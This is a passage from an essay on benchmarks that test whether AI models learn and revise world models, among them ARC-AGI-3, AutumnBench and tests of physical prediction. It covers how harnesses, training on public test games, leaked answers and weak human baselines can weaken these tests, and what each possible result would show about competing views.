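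The benchmark still falls short of the full test. It doesn't require written predictions, so the score can't show how often a model made a wrong prediction and then revised it. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside the games.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) separate learning about a world from answering questions about it. Their procedure, WorldTest, first lets a system explore without a goal or reward, with unlimited restarts. It then sets a task in an altered version of the same world. WorldTest reveals the type of task beforehand but not the details, so the system can't just practise the answer.

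AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the game of Nim. Each world comes with three tasks.

- In masked-frame prediction, the system watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing content of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes during play, and the system has to report the earliest moment at which it did. It gets partial credit for a late report and none for a premature one.
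- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without restarting.

The human baseline, drawn from 517 participants, was higher than the scores of all five models in every world and on every type of task. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* reports a human score of 0.935 out of 1. But the models all date from 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet, two Gemini 2.5 models, o3 and a Qwen3 model). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen from almost zero to 100%, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

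The models' failures are more informative than their scores. Some models detected that new observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but still used those rules to make predictions. The models also experimented less carefully than people did. People spent about 12.5% of their varied actions on restarting and another 12.5% on waiting to see what would happen, while no model spent more than 7% on the two combined. In 31 of the 43 worlds, Claude never restarted. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which tests whether a result was a fluke. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these behaviours and performance is only a correlation, and that nobody has shown that restarting more would have helped the models.

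### Tests of physical prediction

Current tests of physical prediction are further from what is needed. In *WorldCoder-Bench* and *ExeWorldBench*, models write programs that produce working three-dimensional worlds. These tests can distinguish worlds that behave correctly from worlds that only look right, because a program can run each world and measure what happens.

In *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), the best of nine models, GPT-5.4, had a core score of 27.8%, and the average was 21.7%. The newer models in *ExeWorldBench* (2026) met the requirements for the starting scene much more reliably than the requirements for how the scene should behave and end. Even when given all the parts, they had trouble arranging them into a working mechanism. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did far better at this than other models that also ran without additional agent software, but still worse than the systems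 that had it.

A model can fail these tests because it is bad at writing long programs, and it can pass them without dealing with a real object. A closer test would show a system a stack of unfamiliar objects, have it write down what will happen when a robot pushes the stack, and then have the robot push it. Using real objects avoids relying on a simulator that might share the model's mistakes. The system would then have to use what it had seen to predict the result of the next push.

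### What can weaken the tests

Software around a model may do part of the checking. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that makes a model write a game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything observed so far, and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Some of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better result, but most of it must have come from the harness. Retrodict, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, has to show that a proposed rule fits the recorded history before acting on the rule.

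These systems check their proposals, but the network is not responsible for the whole procedure. The model proposed the rules and wrote the revisions, while people required that every rule be tested against the evidence. GPT-6 Astra's maze programs differ because the model itself initiated the comparison. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for a model without tools, a model that can write its own tools, and a model inside a harness that requires it to check.

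Another problem is that developers can train on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or on thousands of similar ones, until the games are no longer unfamiliar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that frontier models at the time could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered. Hidden games help, and Warrier and colleagues also keep some of their problems private. But if a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every frame of a hidden game.

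Competitions that run offline avoid this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that had one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. It tested guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, kept a file of the guesses it had ruled out, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. No weights changed in response to the test games, so whatever the agent learned about them was in its context and files.

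A question can also leak its own answer, as when Jia's prompts included the code of the right response. For questions about the world, the answer may already be on the web, which can be avoided by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Warrier and colleagues found that scores on AutumnBench also depended on how the prompt was worded, and they recommend reporting results for several wordings.

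Finally, most people would fail some standards. "Humans can solve every game" doesn't mean that each person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of the 12 people who played the game sp80 completed all its levels, and 3 of 13 completed su15. The baseline for each level is based only on the people who completed that level.

AutumnBench's human standard is more demanding still. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score because some participants made little effort. On a problem with no partial credit, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks under the usual percentile calculation. A group could therefore get a perfect "human" score even if each person solved only a quarter of the problems, as long as five people solved each one. A model below this standard may still do better than most participants.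 To find out whether it checks as well as a person, researchers should compare it with individual people who are making an effort.

### What each result would count against

If a language model without tools could find planted errors and tell its own right answers from its wrong ones in subjects where no grader had marked its answers during training, that would be strong evidence against the view that something outside the network must do the checking. If it could do this only in mathematics and programming, Sutton and Kambhampati could fairly say that the skill was limited to subjects where outside checkers had been used to train it. A model that consistently succeeded when the facts changed but the wording didn't would count against Brooks's description of models as saying what an answer should sound like.

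Sutskever's view would be less plausible if a network that predicted text extremely well kept giving the old answer after the facts in its prompt changed. A pass would be harder to interpret, because most released models have also had reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to give the same tests to a base model, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show it the task. If the base model passed, the skill would have come from learning to predict text. If the model passed only after reinforcement learning, that training might have taught it the skill or brought out something it had already learned.

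LeCun's view implies that a model not trained on sight and action will do badly at predicting what real objects do and revising its predictions. A model trained only on text could take this test through written sensor readings, and passing would be strong evidence against his view. The ARC-AGI-3 results are only weak evidence against it, because the player sees an exact grid and the rules are simple. If only models trained on video and action passed the test, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that text is enough. A robot trained on sight and action that ignores a changed request shows that such training isn't sufficient, which is consistent with LeCun's claim that it is necessary.

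Some disagreements would remain whatever the tests showed. A planner that never failed in testing would still lack the guarantee Kambhampati wants, because after 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Researchers also can't distinguish a network with a world model from a large enough look-up table by behaviour alone, so they would still have to intervene inside the network, as they did with Othello-GPT.

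Other disputes are about what words mean. If a robot passed all five tests, Gupta and Pruthi could still deny that it understands anything, and Floridi, Jia and Tohmé could deny that it has grounding in their sense.
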